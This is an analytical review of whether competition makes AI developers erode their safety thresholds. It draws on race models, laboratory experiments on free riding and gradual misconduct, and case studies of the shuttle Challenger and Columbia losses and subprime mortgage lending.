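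Safer technology can also make the race more dangerous. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if the risk of disaster per attempt is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard holds back. Above 20%, the leader waits too, and if the laggard catches up, both use a weaker version. Reducing the risk per attempt from 21% to 16% would therefore raise the chance that the race ends in disaster. Once both states always deploy their most powerful version, further reductions in risk make disaster less likely.

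A leader may also deploy early to end the race before a reckless laggard causes a disaster. People who build advanced AI offer a similar defence when they say they think their own participation improves the odds of a good outcome. In the model, this reasoning can be sound for each state and still add to the danger.

Although this race unfolds over time, it is not a ratchet. Stafford and colleagues consider only strategies that depend on how much each state currently knows, so a state can't punish its rival for an earlier deployment or treat that deployment as a precedent. But the model sometimes has several equilibria, and in some cases each state holds back if and only if it expects its rival to do so. Stafford and colleagues study the safest equilibrium. If a crossing destroyed the expectation of restraint, it could plausibly move both states to a riskier equilibrium, which neither would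 have reason to leave on its own. That would explain one lasting drop in safety thresholds, but not repeated drops.

### What competitors know about each other

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of winning. It also finds that states that learn their rivals' capabilities compete less if they are far apart, but cut safety drastically if they are close. On balance, public knowledge of everyone's capability is safer than private knowledge, except in races where small leads are highly decisive. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins, so any lead is decisive. This may be why public knowledge looks worse there, at least when enmity is high.

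*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises two newer models. In the first, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues show that splitting an industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. In the second, by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms exposed to the same disaster choose how fast to advance towards a rising safety threshold. They can race indefinitely if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Keeping to a moderate pace is harder if they can hide their capabilities.

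Firms that compete repeatedly can make their own restraint depend on their rival's, but only if they can see what the rival is doing. This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that ignorance is safest, because the teams in their model choose only once. Knowledge can then intensify competition but can't help anyone enforce restraint.

All of these results concern knowledge of capabilities, whereas the developers in the earlier example gradually lowered their thresholds because they underestimated each other's safeguards. If developers test each other's models to correct these mistakes, they may also learn how close the race is. Sharing evidence about safeguards while revealing little about the next model would reduce that risk.

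### Conditions for cooperation

The usual argument for racing treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out this argument with illustrative payoffs, but rejects it. Each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does. Han and colleagues' short race has the same structure when *p* is between 0.33 and about 0.67. Such a dilemma would explain why standards are low, but not why a rival's crossing would lower them.

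*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written at OpenAI, considers what could change a company's choice between developing responsibly and cutting corners. The company compares the expected payoff of each, given the probability *q* that its rival develops responsibly. With the payoffs above, developing responsibly (holding back) yields 3*q* and cutting corners (racing) yields 4*q* + 2(1 − *q*), which is always more. Suppose that regulators, courts or customers reduce the payoff from racing by 1.5. Racing then yields 0.5 + 2*q*, and holding back is better if *q* is above one half.

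Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate: trust that the others will cooperate, a large gain when everyone cooperates, a small loss from cooperating alone, a small gain from exploiting a careful rival, and a large loss when nobody is careful. The cost of 1.5 in the example affects the last two. Askell and colleagues think such costs are the most plausible reason drug companies, which also benefit from reaching the market early, haven't abandoned product safety.

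A loss of trust can spread from one company to another. If a rival visibly cuts its safeguards and *q* drops from 0.6 to 0.4, a company in the example stops cooperating, which gives others less reason to trust it. Askell and colleagues describe this as a vicious cycle and note that some willingness to forgive can keep a mistake from starting one. They also expect cooperation to be easier than one-shot games suggest, because companies that deal with each other repeatedly can build trust and fear retaliation.

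Whether the reaction spreads depends on how many rivals' defections each company will tolerate. Suppose A abandons its threshold, and B, C, D and E would do the same after one, two, three and four rivals respectively have done so. B follows A, C follows once B has, and so on until no threshold remains. If C would instead wait for a third defection, the process stops with B. Two industries that differ only in one company's tolerance can therefore react very differently to the same crossing. In this model, unlike the one-shot models, C responds to B's relaxation as well as A's.

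A laggard may also need something in return for cooperating. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a self-enforcing pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. When the rewards for leading are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too wide nor too narrow.

### Conspicuous lines

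Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining between nuclear powers, considered why enemies in a war often respect limits they have never negotiated. In *Arms and Influence* (1966) he argued that such limits need to be simple and conspicuous, so that each side can expect the other to recognise them. A ban on all poison gas meets this requirement, but a rule that permits a little gas doesn't, because each side can decide in its own favour how much is allowed, where and in what circumstances.

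Most AI safety standards are closer to the second rule. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and honest people could disagree about whether a slightly weaker monitoring system still meets that standard. Askell and colleagues warn that if an agreement is unclear, there may be no definite point at which a company has broken it and others can respond. A rule against releasing the weights of any model above a certain level of ability would be more conspicuous, at least if everyone measured ability the same way.

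A conspicuous line is also more fragile once someone crosses it. It holds partly because the parties expect that nobody will cross it, and a single open violation can destroy that expectation. Schelling thought that using even a small nuclear weapon, no more destructive than conventional explosives, would matter because it would end a tradition of non-use. After a violation, the parties need a new place to stop, and there may be no other that stands out. A graded standard is therefore more exposed to the slow accumulation of small violations, while a conspicuous line may hold for longer and then give way suddenly.

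### From the models to real companies

None of these models takes its parameter values from AI companies. Han and colleagues say they turned to theory because data on the AI race are hard to get. The models' results depend on the enmity between developers and on how much more skill matters than cutting corners, but nobody has measured either. Depending on these values, a closer race or better information can increase or reduce safety, so someone free to choose them can fit a model to almost any behaviour.

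Many of the models also assume a decisive prize for finishing first. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars tend to reject the label "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a specific weapon. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that the competition may have no finish line and that being first may bring little advantage, since later entrants can learn from the leader's work and mistakes. Competition among companies that already earn money from their AI models may be closer to Han and colleagues' long race, in which safe behavior does better.

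The models represent each competitor as a single decision-maker with clear goals, whereas real companies contain safety researchers, investors and lawyers who disagree. To analyse a bad case, Askell and colleagues mostly treat companies as if they cared only about profit, but they warn that doing so can be self-fulfilling. The models also reduce safety to one number or a choice between two options, although a company can keep its capability threshold, weaken the safeguards attached to it and improve its testing in the same month.

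The models show that the same behaviour can have different causes. In Han and colleagues' short race, a developer facing a *p* of 0.6 and one facing a *p* of 0.7 both do best to be unsafe when their rival is unsafe, but only the second would stay safe if its rival did. Telling them apart requires knowing what each does when its rival is safe. An experimenter can arrange that comparison, but someone watching the AI industry usually can't.

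## Experiments on rivals' risk-taking and gradual decline

In the experiment closest to AI development, Fernández Domingos and Han varied the danger of cutting corners and let the two players in each race respond to each other freely. They didn't compare people who had a careless rival with people who had a careful one. Older experiments on shared funds and on cheating don't involve technology, but they test parts of the ratchet that a short race can't, such as whether standards keep falling when each person responds to the others by doing slightly less than they did.

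### A race between two players

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online and paired them at random. Each player ran an imaginary company in a race for "technological supremacy"; the instructions didn't mention AI. In every round both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time, then saw each other's choice. Safe moved a company forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on it had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever had taken more steps won 100 units of experimental currency, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

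Players also earned a little money each round. Two Safe players got 1 unit each and two Unsafe players got 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe one 0.6. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk. The same rule applied to players who tied, and losers faced no risk.

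In May 2024, before collecting any data, the researchers registered two main predictions: that players would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a player's taste for gambling, measured beforehand with a choice among six bets, would predict Unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction, as players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time from the second round on, and their choice of bet made no detectable difference.

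They added the 10% group after seeing how people behaved in the first two. Its players chose Unsafe 64% of the time, which suggests that a very low risk does make people less careful. However, the groups weren't fully comparable, because they were recruited at different times and 69% of the players in the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. Once the regression controlled for such differences, the effect of the maximum risk was no longer statistically significant.

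The prize may explain why players cared so little whether the maximum risk of a setback was 60% or 90%, because even at 90% it rewarded being slightly less safe than the other player. In a nine-round race against somebody who always chooses Safe, a player who does the same ties and ends up with 59 units. A player who chooses Unsafe once wins outright, and even in the 90% group the chance of a setback is only 10%, so the expected earnings are about 99 units. An opponent who expects this can win by choosing Unsafe twice, and so on, until the risk of a setback makes winning unattractive.

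### How players responded to each other

After finding no support for either prediction, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for what did predict Unsafe choices. In their main regression, which covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, the strongest predictor was the opponent's previous move. An Unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8 (a coefficient of 0.607 in the fullest version of the regression). For someone who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time, that raises the chance to about 65%.

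This figure applies to players who had just chosen Safe themselves, in a race that was roughly level. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the odds rose about 2.7 times, although it is somewhat uncertain whether the two groups differ. Players were also more likely to return to Safe after the opponent had chosen Safe.

A response of this size would not produce a ratchet by itself. If each player chooses Unsafe 50% of the time after the other plays Safe and 65% of the time after the other plays Unsafe, one additional Unsafe move raises the opponent's chance of choosing Unsafe by 15 percentage points. That raises the first player's chance in the following round by about 2 points, which in turn raises the opponent's by a fraction of a point. The effect dies out within a few rounds unless something else sustains it.

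*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* takes its title from a different result, for which the evidence is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step that a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, which is consistent with a fear of falling behind. But among players who had just chosen Unsafe, being ahead went with slightly more Unsafe play. In a simpler regression that estimates one average effect of position for all players, being behind doesn't make players less careful.

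They also report that the winner's and the loser's shares of Unsafe choices are correlated within pairs. This alone doesn't show that the players influenced each other, because some correlation would appear even if they ignored each other. Only Unsafe choices create a lead in this game, so the winner is always the player who chose Unsafe more often. The two shares would therefore be correlated for the same reason that the larger and the smaller of two unrelated random numbers are.

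### What an exploratory result is worth

The findings about opponents and race position are exploratory, meaning that Fernández Domingos and Han looked for them after their planned tests had failed. Researchers who try enough predictors and subgroups will find something that looks significant by chance. At the usual 5% level, one in twenty unrelated factors will pass on average. The result about falling behind only just passes (*p* = 0.048) and would fail after any correction for multiple testing. The result about the opponent's last move (*p* = 0.002) is harder to dismiss.

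Random pairing also supports it, because reckless players could not seek each other out. But the regression has no term for the round number. If everyone became less careful as the race went on, an opponent's last move would predict a player's next one without having influenced it. The preregistered type of regression also gives a weaker result. It allows each pair its own general level of Unsafe play, and the coefficient for the opponent's move falls to 0.282, or odds about 1.3 times as high, with a *p* of 0.057. This regression may be too strict, since two players who pushed each other into Unsafe play early on and stayed there would count simply as an unsafe pair.

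The researchers warn against treating any of these numbers as the causal effect of one move on the next. A follow-up could measure that effect by pairing people with a programmed opponent that plays Unsafe in randomly chosen rounds. Until someone runs that study, the experiment makes it plausible that people answer unsafe moves with unsafe moves, but it doesn't show how strong that response is.

They also built a model to explain the results. It adds a fourth strategy to the three in Han and colleagues' model, which is to start with Unsafe and then copy the opponent. The model reproduces the differences between the groups, but they chose the strategies after seeing the data, and the fit is best when the model includes a lot of random behaviour. It is still relevant to the ratchet, because two players who both start with Unsafe and then copy each other never return to Safe, although each would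 do so as soon as the other did.

In this game, a setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI developer's mistake could harm millions of people who had no part in the decision. It isn't obvious which way this difference biases the result, because if others bore the harm, selfish players would be more reckless and considerate ones more careful. The experiment can test whether players follow an opponent's Unsafe move for competitive reasons, but not whether they follow it because their own marginal risk is small, since the opponent's move created no danger to add to.

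### Giving slightly less than others

Economists have studied gradual decline for decades with the public goods game. In a typical version, four people each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally, so each token contributed returns 0.4 tokens to the person who gave it and 1.6 to the group as a whole. If all four contribute everything, each ends up with 32 tokens instead of 20. But each person would do better by keeping their own tokens and sharing in what the others give.

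People usually contribute a fair amount at first and then less with each round. Fischbacher and Gächter (2010), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, tried to explain why. One possibility is that people are willing to match what others give but come to expect less from them over time. Another is that some group members are free riders, who give nothing, and this lowers the contributions of members who match the average, just as a single defector affected the developers in the earlier example.

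A third possibility is that everybody gives slightly less than they expect from the others, which requires neither pessimism nor a free rider. Suppose they give 90% of what they expect, and expect whatever the others gave last time. Contributions that start at 10 tokens fall to 9, then 8.1, and reach 3.5 after ten rounds and 1.2 after twenty. They approach zero even though everyone in the group is fairly generous, in the sense that each would give a great deal if the others did.

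To tell these explanations apart, Fischbacher and Gächter measured preferences and expectations separately. In one part of the experiment, participants stated how much they would contribute for each average amount the others might give. In another, they played the game repeatedly and stated what they expected the others to do. Some participants did the two parts in the opposite order. Fischbacher and Gächter conclude that the third explanation accounts for the decline. Many people want to contribute somewhat less than others do, and this preference makes cooperation fragile more than changing expectations or the mixture of types does, so free riding eventually becomes universal although most people aren't selfish.

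This is the closest laboratory analogue of a ratchet. Unlike developers who only match the weakest, people who aim slightly below the average never settle, because each reduction lowers the average that the others follow. The decline can also start without anyone defecting first. In an industry that behaved this way, removing the most careless company would slow the decline but not stop it, because the remaining companies would keep undercutting one another.

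The first part of the experiment also provides the comparison missing from the two-player race, because each participant answered for both generous and stingy groups. If someone gives 15 tokens to a generous group and 4 to a stingy one, the difference is due to the others' conduct, not that person's general character.

The decline is among the better-established findings in experimental economics. Fischbacher and Gächter cite many experiments that found it, including some based on the prisoner's dilemma, and compare it with the overuse of shared natural resources. It is less certain how closely the decline resembles the behaviour of AI developers. Players in a public goods game haven't promised to contribute a particular amount, so they break no commitment when they give less. They are also told exactly what the group gave, while a developer has to guess how strong its rivals' safeguards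 are. Finally, the players only partly matched what others gave, whereas a developer's policy may require it to stay safer than its rivals.

### Whether people notice small steps

A slow decline in safety would be more dangerous than a sudden one if people overlooked it. *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) seemed to show that they do. Participants looked at pictures of a jar of pennies and decided whether to approve someone else's estimate of how much money it held. They earned 4% of every estimate they approved, but one approval in ten was checked, and they lost $5 if that estimate was more than 10% off.

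The jar always held about $10. One group saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, then a jump to $14. The other saw the estimates rise by 40 cents a round until they also reached $14 in the eleventh. After that, both groups judged identical estimates. The group that had seen the gradual rise approved 52% of them, while the group that had seen the jump approved 24%. Approving a $14 estimate earned 56 cents and cost an average of 50 cents in penalties, so neither group had much to gain.

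In later versions, Gino and Bazerman removed the financial reward for approving, and the gap shrank to 31% against 16%. When they paid people a dollar for each correct judgement, it was 19% against 3%. They concluded that people partly fail to see misconduct that grows slowly. But some participants who saw the gradual rise may instead have learned the wrong idea of what $10 in pennies looks like. The group that saw the jump had ten accurate estimates to learn from, and the other group had very few. When asked for their own estimates, participants who had seen the gradual rise said $11.14 on average, and the others $10.23.

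A more serious reason to set the result aside is that a direct replication of one of the studies, in which Bazerman took part, did not confirm the original finding. In February 2025 he wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors report on the data behind their joint papers, that he had lost faith in the paper's claims and no longer stood by them. According to the same page, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and Bazerman never had access to the raw data. *The Fraudulent Science of Success* reports that an internal Harvard inquiry found research misconduct by Gino in four papers, which she has denied. The failed replication bears more directly on the pennies experiment than that inquiry does. Williams and colleagues' "boiling frog" may still describe how risk from AI accumulates, but Gino and Bazerman's paper can't be used to support it.

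### From small transgressions to larger ones

In *The Slippery Slope* (2015), Welsh and colleagues studied people's own misconduct rather than their tolerance of other people's. Participants solved problems for money over several rounds and could cheat. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, the researchers used hidden code numbers on the worksheets and answers to identify cheating after participants had thrown away their papers and left.

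For one group, the reward for cheating grew gradually. According to the researchers, quoted by Big Think, half of this group cheated in the first round, when a problem was worth 25 cents, and 60% cheated in the last, when it was worth $2.50. Another group could not cheat until the last round, when only about 30% did so for the same $2.50.

The researchers attribute the difference to "moral disengagement", the habit of explaining away one's own misconduct. Two of them, Snyder and Christian, told UNC Kenan-Flagler, their business school, that people might think "No one got hurt" or "Everyone does it", and then feel free to do something slightly worse next time. An AI developer can use the first excuse after releasing a model with weaker safeguards and seeing no disaster, and the second by pointing to its rivals' releases.

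But by the last round, the group with the gradual rewards had already had two chances to cheat, and nobody had stopped those who did. The other group had no such experience. The first group could therefore have cheated more because its members thought they were less likely to be caught, even if nobody's moral standards had changed. These explanations may be hard to separate for a developer, since one that first relaxes a safety threshold without penalty from regulators or customers also learns what it can get away with.

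By contrast, *We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First* (Jacobs) reports on four experiments suggesting that people more often become corrupt abruptly than gradually. A single large transgression may be easier to justify to oneself than a series of small ones, each of which needs its own excuse. The two sets of results concern different acts, cheating on a test and corruption, so both could be right. Given these conflicting results and the failed replication of the penny study, there is no good basis for assuming that people generally move into serious misconduct more easily by small steps than by one large one.

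### What the designs say about the five links

None of these experiments includes a capability threshold, so none can show a rival crossing one, which is the first step in a ratchet. Their relevance to the later steps varies.

| Experiment | What it bears on | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Fernández Domingos and Han | Whether a rival's act leads to a lower standard (links 2 and 3) | Exploratory, and nobody controlled the rival's moves |
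| Fischbacher and Gächter | Whether others' conduct causes the reduction, and whether each reduction prompts another (links 2 to 5) | Players had made no commitment that they could break |
| Gino and Bazerman | Whether observers accept a lowered standard as the new reference (link 4) | A replication failed |
| Welsh and colleagues | Whether one relaxation makes the next easier for the same person (links 2 and 5) | No rival was involved |

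The race and the public goods game gave different results on the fifth link. Players in the race tended to return to Safe when their opponent did, so safety could recover after a decline. Contributions to a common pool tend to keep falling because few people will stay more generous than the rest for long. The difference may arise partly because the race offered only two choices. A player who matches an opponent exactly can restore full safety in one move, while someone choosing an amount can always give a little less than the others and still feel cooperative. AI safeguards are more like contributions in this respect, since a developer can trim its monitoring or shorten its tests by almost any amount.

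Role-play exercises could cover more of the chain at once. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues used this approach in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (2025). When people play companies or governments in a simulated race, they can bargain, make promises and give reasons, so an observer may hear a player justify a weaker safeguard by pointing to a rival. That would be evidence about motives, which a record of Safe and Unsafe choices doesn't contain. But the organisers choose the scenario, and players invited to a simulated race may race because they think they are expected to. Unless the organisers also run matching sessions in which the rival behaves well, the exercise can suggest how a ratchet might begin but can't show how likely it is.

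### From participants to companies

Participants in these experiments were mostly students or online workers playing for small sums. In the race, a participant could earn at most £7 for about 20 minutes' work, and nobody would learn who had chosen Unsafe. A company that weakens its safeguards risks lawsuits, resignations and a damaged reputation, which should make it more careful than an anonymous player. It also stands to gain or lose billions, and much of the harm from a mistake would fall on other people, which should make it less careful. Nobody can calculate the net effect of these differences, so the size of an effect in the laboratory is a poor guide to its size in the industry.

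The direction of an effect carries over better, at least where it has a simple cause. People contribute less when others contribute less partly because they dislike being exploited, and executives probably do too. But most participants decided alone within a minute or two, whereas a release decision at an AI company takes weeks and involves safety researchers, lawyers and managers. Some of them may notice a slow decline that a single person would miss, or refuse to go along with it. Each may also rely on the others to object. Gino and Bazerman raise this second possibility about their own task, in which participants knew that somebody else might check the estimate after them.

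The largest gap in these experiments is that no participants announced a standard in advance. An experimenter could add this fairly easily by having some players publish a minimum standard before the race and others publish the same standard with an exception for careless rivals. A programmed opponent would then defect in half of the races. If players with the exception lowered their standard further than the others, or were slower to restore it after the opponent returned to Safe, that would be much more direct evidence about competitor clauses than any of these experiments provides.

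## Case studies of standards eroding in other fields

NASA had written safety standards when it lost the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. The inquiries published internal memos, test results and testimony that show in detail how NASA came to accept damage that its own designs ruled out. But NASA wasn't copying a careless competitor. US mortgage lending before the 2008 financial crisis offers some evidence of how rivals affect each other's standards.

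### Challenger's O-rings

Each shuttle took off with two solid-fuel boosters made of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint between segments, and putty shielded them from the hot gas inside. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings. But in a 1977 test, the joints opened slightly under pressure when they should have tightened. A NASA engineer wrote that year that leaving the design as it was would be "unacceptable", but NASA and Thiokol kept the basic design.

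The shuttle first flew in April 1981. Hot gas damaged a ring on the second flight.

| Flight | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches | Nobody reported it at the top-level review before the next flight |
| February 1984 | Gas eroded two primary rings | Managers accepted some erosion on future flights, because Thiokol calculated that it could not exceed 0.090 inches and a ring with 0.095 inches of simulated erosion still sealed in the laboratory |
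| January 1985 | Gas got past primary rings, and heat reached a secondary ring for the first time | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but […] acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A primary ring never sealed and lost 0.171 inches, and the secondary ring eroded too | A NASA manager imposed a formal "launch constraint", then waived it for every later flight |

On 28 January 1986, Challenger lifted off with its booster joints at about 31°F, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight. A joint failed and all seven astronauts died.

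The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied these decisions in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and called the process the *normalization of deviance*. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains the term as the way departures from norms, such as safety protocols, become ingrained. In Vaughan's account, engineers repeatedly saw signs of danger, and each time officials acknowledged the sign, reviewed the evidence, formally accepted the risk and launched. They compared each new sign with what they had accepted last time instead of with the original design.

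NASA became willing to fly with more kinds of damage, even though no recovered booster showed erosion in the joints between segments deeper than the 0.053 inches found in November 1981. The ring that lost 0.171 inches was in a different joint, at the nozzle, and had lost nearly twice the supposed maximum. Managers concluded that this ring had never been able to seal and that the leak test had missed the fault. They raised the test pressure and kept the calculation for the other joints. Yet engineers already knew that higher test pressure could blow holes in the putty and expose the rings to gas. As NASA raised the test pressure in the nozzle joints in two steps, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%.

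The launch constraint is the closest thing in this story to a capability threshold. It should have held until NASA had fixed the problem or had good reason to think it would not recur. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, imposed it himself and then waived it for the next seven launches, the last of which was Challenger's final flight. NASA's most senior managers apparently didn't know about it. AI developers also write their own thresholds and decide when to make exceptions, but they publish their thresholds.

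Accounts differ on whether the managers knew they were gambling. In *System Effects*, Vaughan argues that each decision to launch made sense to the people making it, because an experimental vehicle had anomalies on every mission and O-ring damage didn't stand out. But the physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission, wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that NASA's management exaggerated the shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy". Some engineers never came to see the damage as normal, even though the official classification of the risk had changed. Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol warned in July 1985 that a similar failure in a joint between segments could kill the crew.

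### Columbia's foam

Seventeen years later, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and hit the wing, and the shuttle broke up on its return. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that NASA had treated foam much as it had treated the O-rings. The design requirements allowed no foam strikes, but NASA already expected to replace damaged heat-shield tiles after every flight, so it came to see the strikes as a maintenance issue. NASA formally called anomalies within past experience "in-family". The board compared that experience to "an elastic waistband" that stretched to hold larger and larger deviations.

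In October 2002 a large piece of foam damaged part of a booster. Managers gave the incident a lower classification than earlier strikes of that kind. They scheduled the corrective work for after the next launch, then postponed it until after Columbia's.

NASA's standards slipped on problems that officials had classed as routine. When it found faulty wiring or cracks in a part whose failure could clearly destroy the shuttle, it still stopped launching, sometimes for months. It is therefore more useful to examine how an organisation classifies a risk than to look for a general decline in its standards.

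The Columbia inquiry's parallel with Challenger isn't independent confirmation of Vaughan's theory. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* notes that she largely wrote the chapter that draws it, though the facts about foam don't depend on her. Challenger and Columbia were also both investigated because a shuttle was lost. Organisations probably accept many anomalies that never cause a disaster, and nobody investigates those as thoroughly, so the two accidents can't show how often normalization ends badly.

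### What a safe record can prove

At NASA, officials argued that a risk was acceptable because the shuttle had flown with it before and come back. Developers can reason the same way about an AI model that has been on the market for a year without a catastrophe, though one such year is little evidence about the risk of a rare harm.

Suppose one analyst thinks a model carries a 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe and another thinks it carries 1%. A year then passes without a catastrophe. The first analyst gave that outcome a probability of 99.9% and the second gave it 99%, so the evidence favours the lower estimate by a factor of about 1.009. Someone who started out thinking the two estimates equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of 50.2%. It would take about 250 years without a catastrophe for the evidence to favour the lower estimate by a factor of ten.

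When harms are frequent, even a short period without one can be strong evidence. If the analysts disagree about whether a model causes one serious fraud a week or ten, a single week without any would favour the lower figure by about 8,000 to 1, assuming the frauds occur independently and someone would have noticed them.

The shuttle falls between these cases. Feynman found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. The managers' figure meant NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. By January 1986, 24 flights had returned safely, which favoured the managers' estimate by a factor of only 1.27. Challenger's loss then favoured the engineers' estimate by a factor of 1,000.

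But the flights had also produced near misses. If the risk of disaster is substantial, these should turn up long before the disaster does. Suppose there are ten near misses for every catastrophe, so that they occur in about 10% of years under the higher estimate in the AI example and 1% under the lower one. One near miss then favours the higher estimate by a factor of ten, far more than a quiet year favours the lower one. Eroded O-rings were near misses, but NASA counted them as successes because the shuttle had returned. Feynman was particularly scornful of the claim that a ring eroded by a third of its radius had "a safety factor of three". He pointed out that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through, the design has already failed.

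A safe record applies only to the conditions that produced it. Before the Challenger disaster, no shuttle had flown with its booster joints below 53°F. For an AI model, those conditions include who uses it, which tools they can connect it to, and which safeguards are in place. A developer that removes a safeguard after a year without incidents can't assume that the safeguard wasn't preventing them.

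### Baselines that nobody remembers

The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described another kind of drift in *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (1995). He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists treats the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal and measures later losses against them. By the time the next generation starts work, the stocks have shrunk, and it treats the smaller stocks as normal. Each generation may notice the losses of its own time and still miss most of the total decline.

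Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues tested the idea in *Rapidly shifting environmental baselines among fishers of the Gulf of California* (2005) by interviewing 108 Mexican fishers from three generations. The oldest named five times as many depleted species as the youngest, few of whom realised that large fish had ever been common. Interviews alone can mislead, because old people may remember the past as better than it was. Papworth and colleagues argued in *Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation* (2009) that researchers also need data showing that the environment changed. Fish populations in the Gulf of California did decline steeply.

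Pauly's shifting baseline syndrome depends on people not knowing what came before, but a developer that uses a moving baseline may know the earlier standard and choose a later comparison anyway. Forgetting could still make that choice easier, since someone who joins an AI company today has no experience of how it made release decisions three years ago. Published safety frameworks help because old versions remain available for comparison.

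Normalization of deviance and shifting baselines both describe drift that can happen within one organisation or community without a rival. They are relevant to whether a lowered standard becomes the new reference and stays there (links 4 and 5), but not to whether a competitor's conduct caused the first reduction.

### Mortgage lenders and their new competitors

Between 2000 and 2006, US lenders nearly tripled their lending of subprime mortgages, which go to borrowers with weak credit histories. In *Credit Booms and Lending Standards*, Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven (2009) asked whether lenders became less strict during this boom, and whether competition was one reason. They used more than 50 million loan applications from 387 metropolitan areas, and measured strictness mainly by the denial rate, the share of applications that lenders refused.

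Denial rates can also fall because applicants become more creditworthy or the economy improves. The researchers therefore compared changes within each area over time and controlled for income, unemployment, house prices and national trends. They also used almost 5 million applications from 2000 to estimate which kinds of applicant lenders refused, predicted denials in later years, and compared the predictions with actual denials. They had no credit scores, so they could not rule out every change in the applicants.

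Subprime lenders refused fewer applicants where applications grew faster and where more lenders competed. A one-standard-deviation increase in the number of competitors was associated with a denial rate 3 percentage points lower, compared with an average denial rate of about 50%. Among prime lenders, who serve safer borrowers, the number of competitors made no detectable difference.

The most relevant result is that subprime lenders already established in an area refused fewer applicants as newcomers' share of applications grew. Dell'Ariccia and colleagues take this as evidence that competition "forced" local lenders to cut their standards, because the newcomers could often borrow more cheaply, at about 2.7% compared with 2.9%.

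The pooled results seem to contradict this, because denial rates across all established lenders rose with the entry of new lenders, even though they fell among prime and subprime lenders separately. Dell'Ariccia and colleagues attribute the rise to lenders' fear that a rival has already turned an applicant down, which grows with the number of lenders. But a shift in applications toward subprime lenders could also produce it. Suppose subprime lenders' share of applications grows from 20% to 30%, while their denial rate falls from 50% to 48% and prime lenders' falls from 18% to 17%. The overall rate still rises, from 24.4% to 26.3%. The subprime figures are therefore the better guide to how subprime lenders responded, but the discrepancy is a reason for some caution.

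Other forces also loosened standards. Lenders refused fewer applicants where they sold more of their loans within a year, perhaps because the investors who bought the loans would bear the losses. Rising house prices made defaults less costly. A boom can also make careful screening less profitable, even if no lender copies a rival. When many applicants are new to the market, a lender has less reason to worry that others have already rejected them, so approving almost everyone may be profitable.

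To separate cause from coincidence, the researchers used outside influences on applications and house prices that should not affect lenders' decisions directly. For applications they used migration into an area. For house prices they used the local share of evangelical Christians combined with an index of how near the end of the world seems. They had no similar measure for the arrival of new lenders, so they relied on the fact that past denial rates in an area barely correlated with later entry, which makes it less likely that strict local lenders had attracted the newcomers. They warn against reading the estimates as simple causal effects. In the abstract of the journal version, Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven (2012) emphasize growing demand for credit.

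The study gives fairly good evidence that established lenders lowered their standards (link 2 of the five) and some evidence that competitors caused this (link 3). The evidence for link 1 is weaker. Newcomers to the subprime market refused 47% of applicants on average, compared with 51% for established lenders, so they were hardly reckless by that market's standards. They seem to have put pressure on established lenders mainly through cheaper money. The study also doesn't test whether established lenders lowered their standards further because other established lenders had lowered theirs (link 4).

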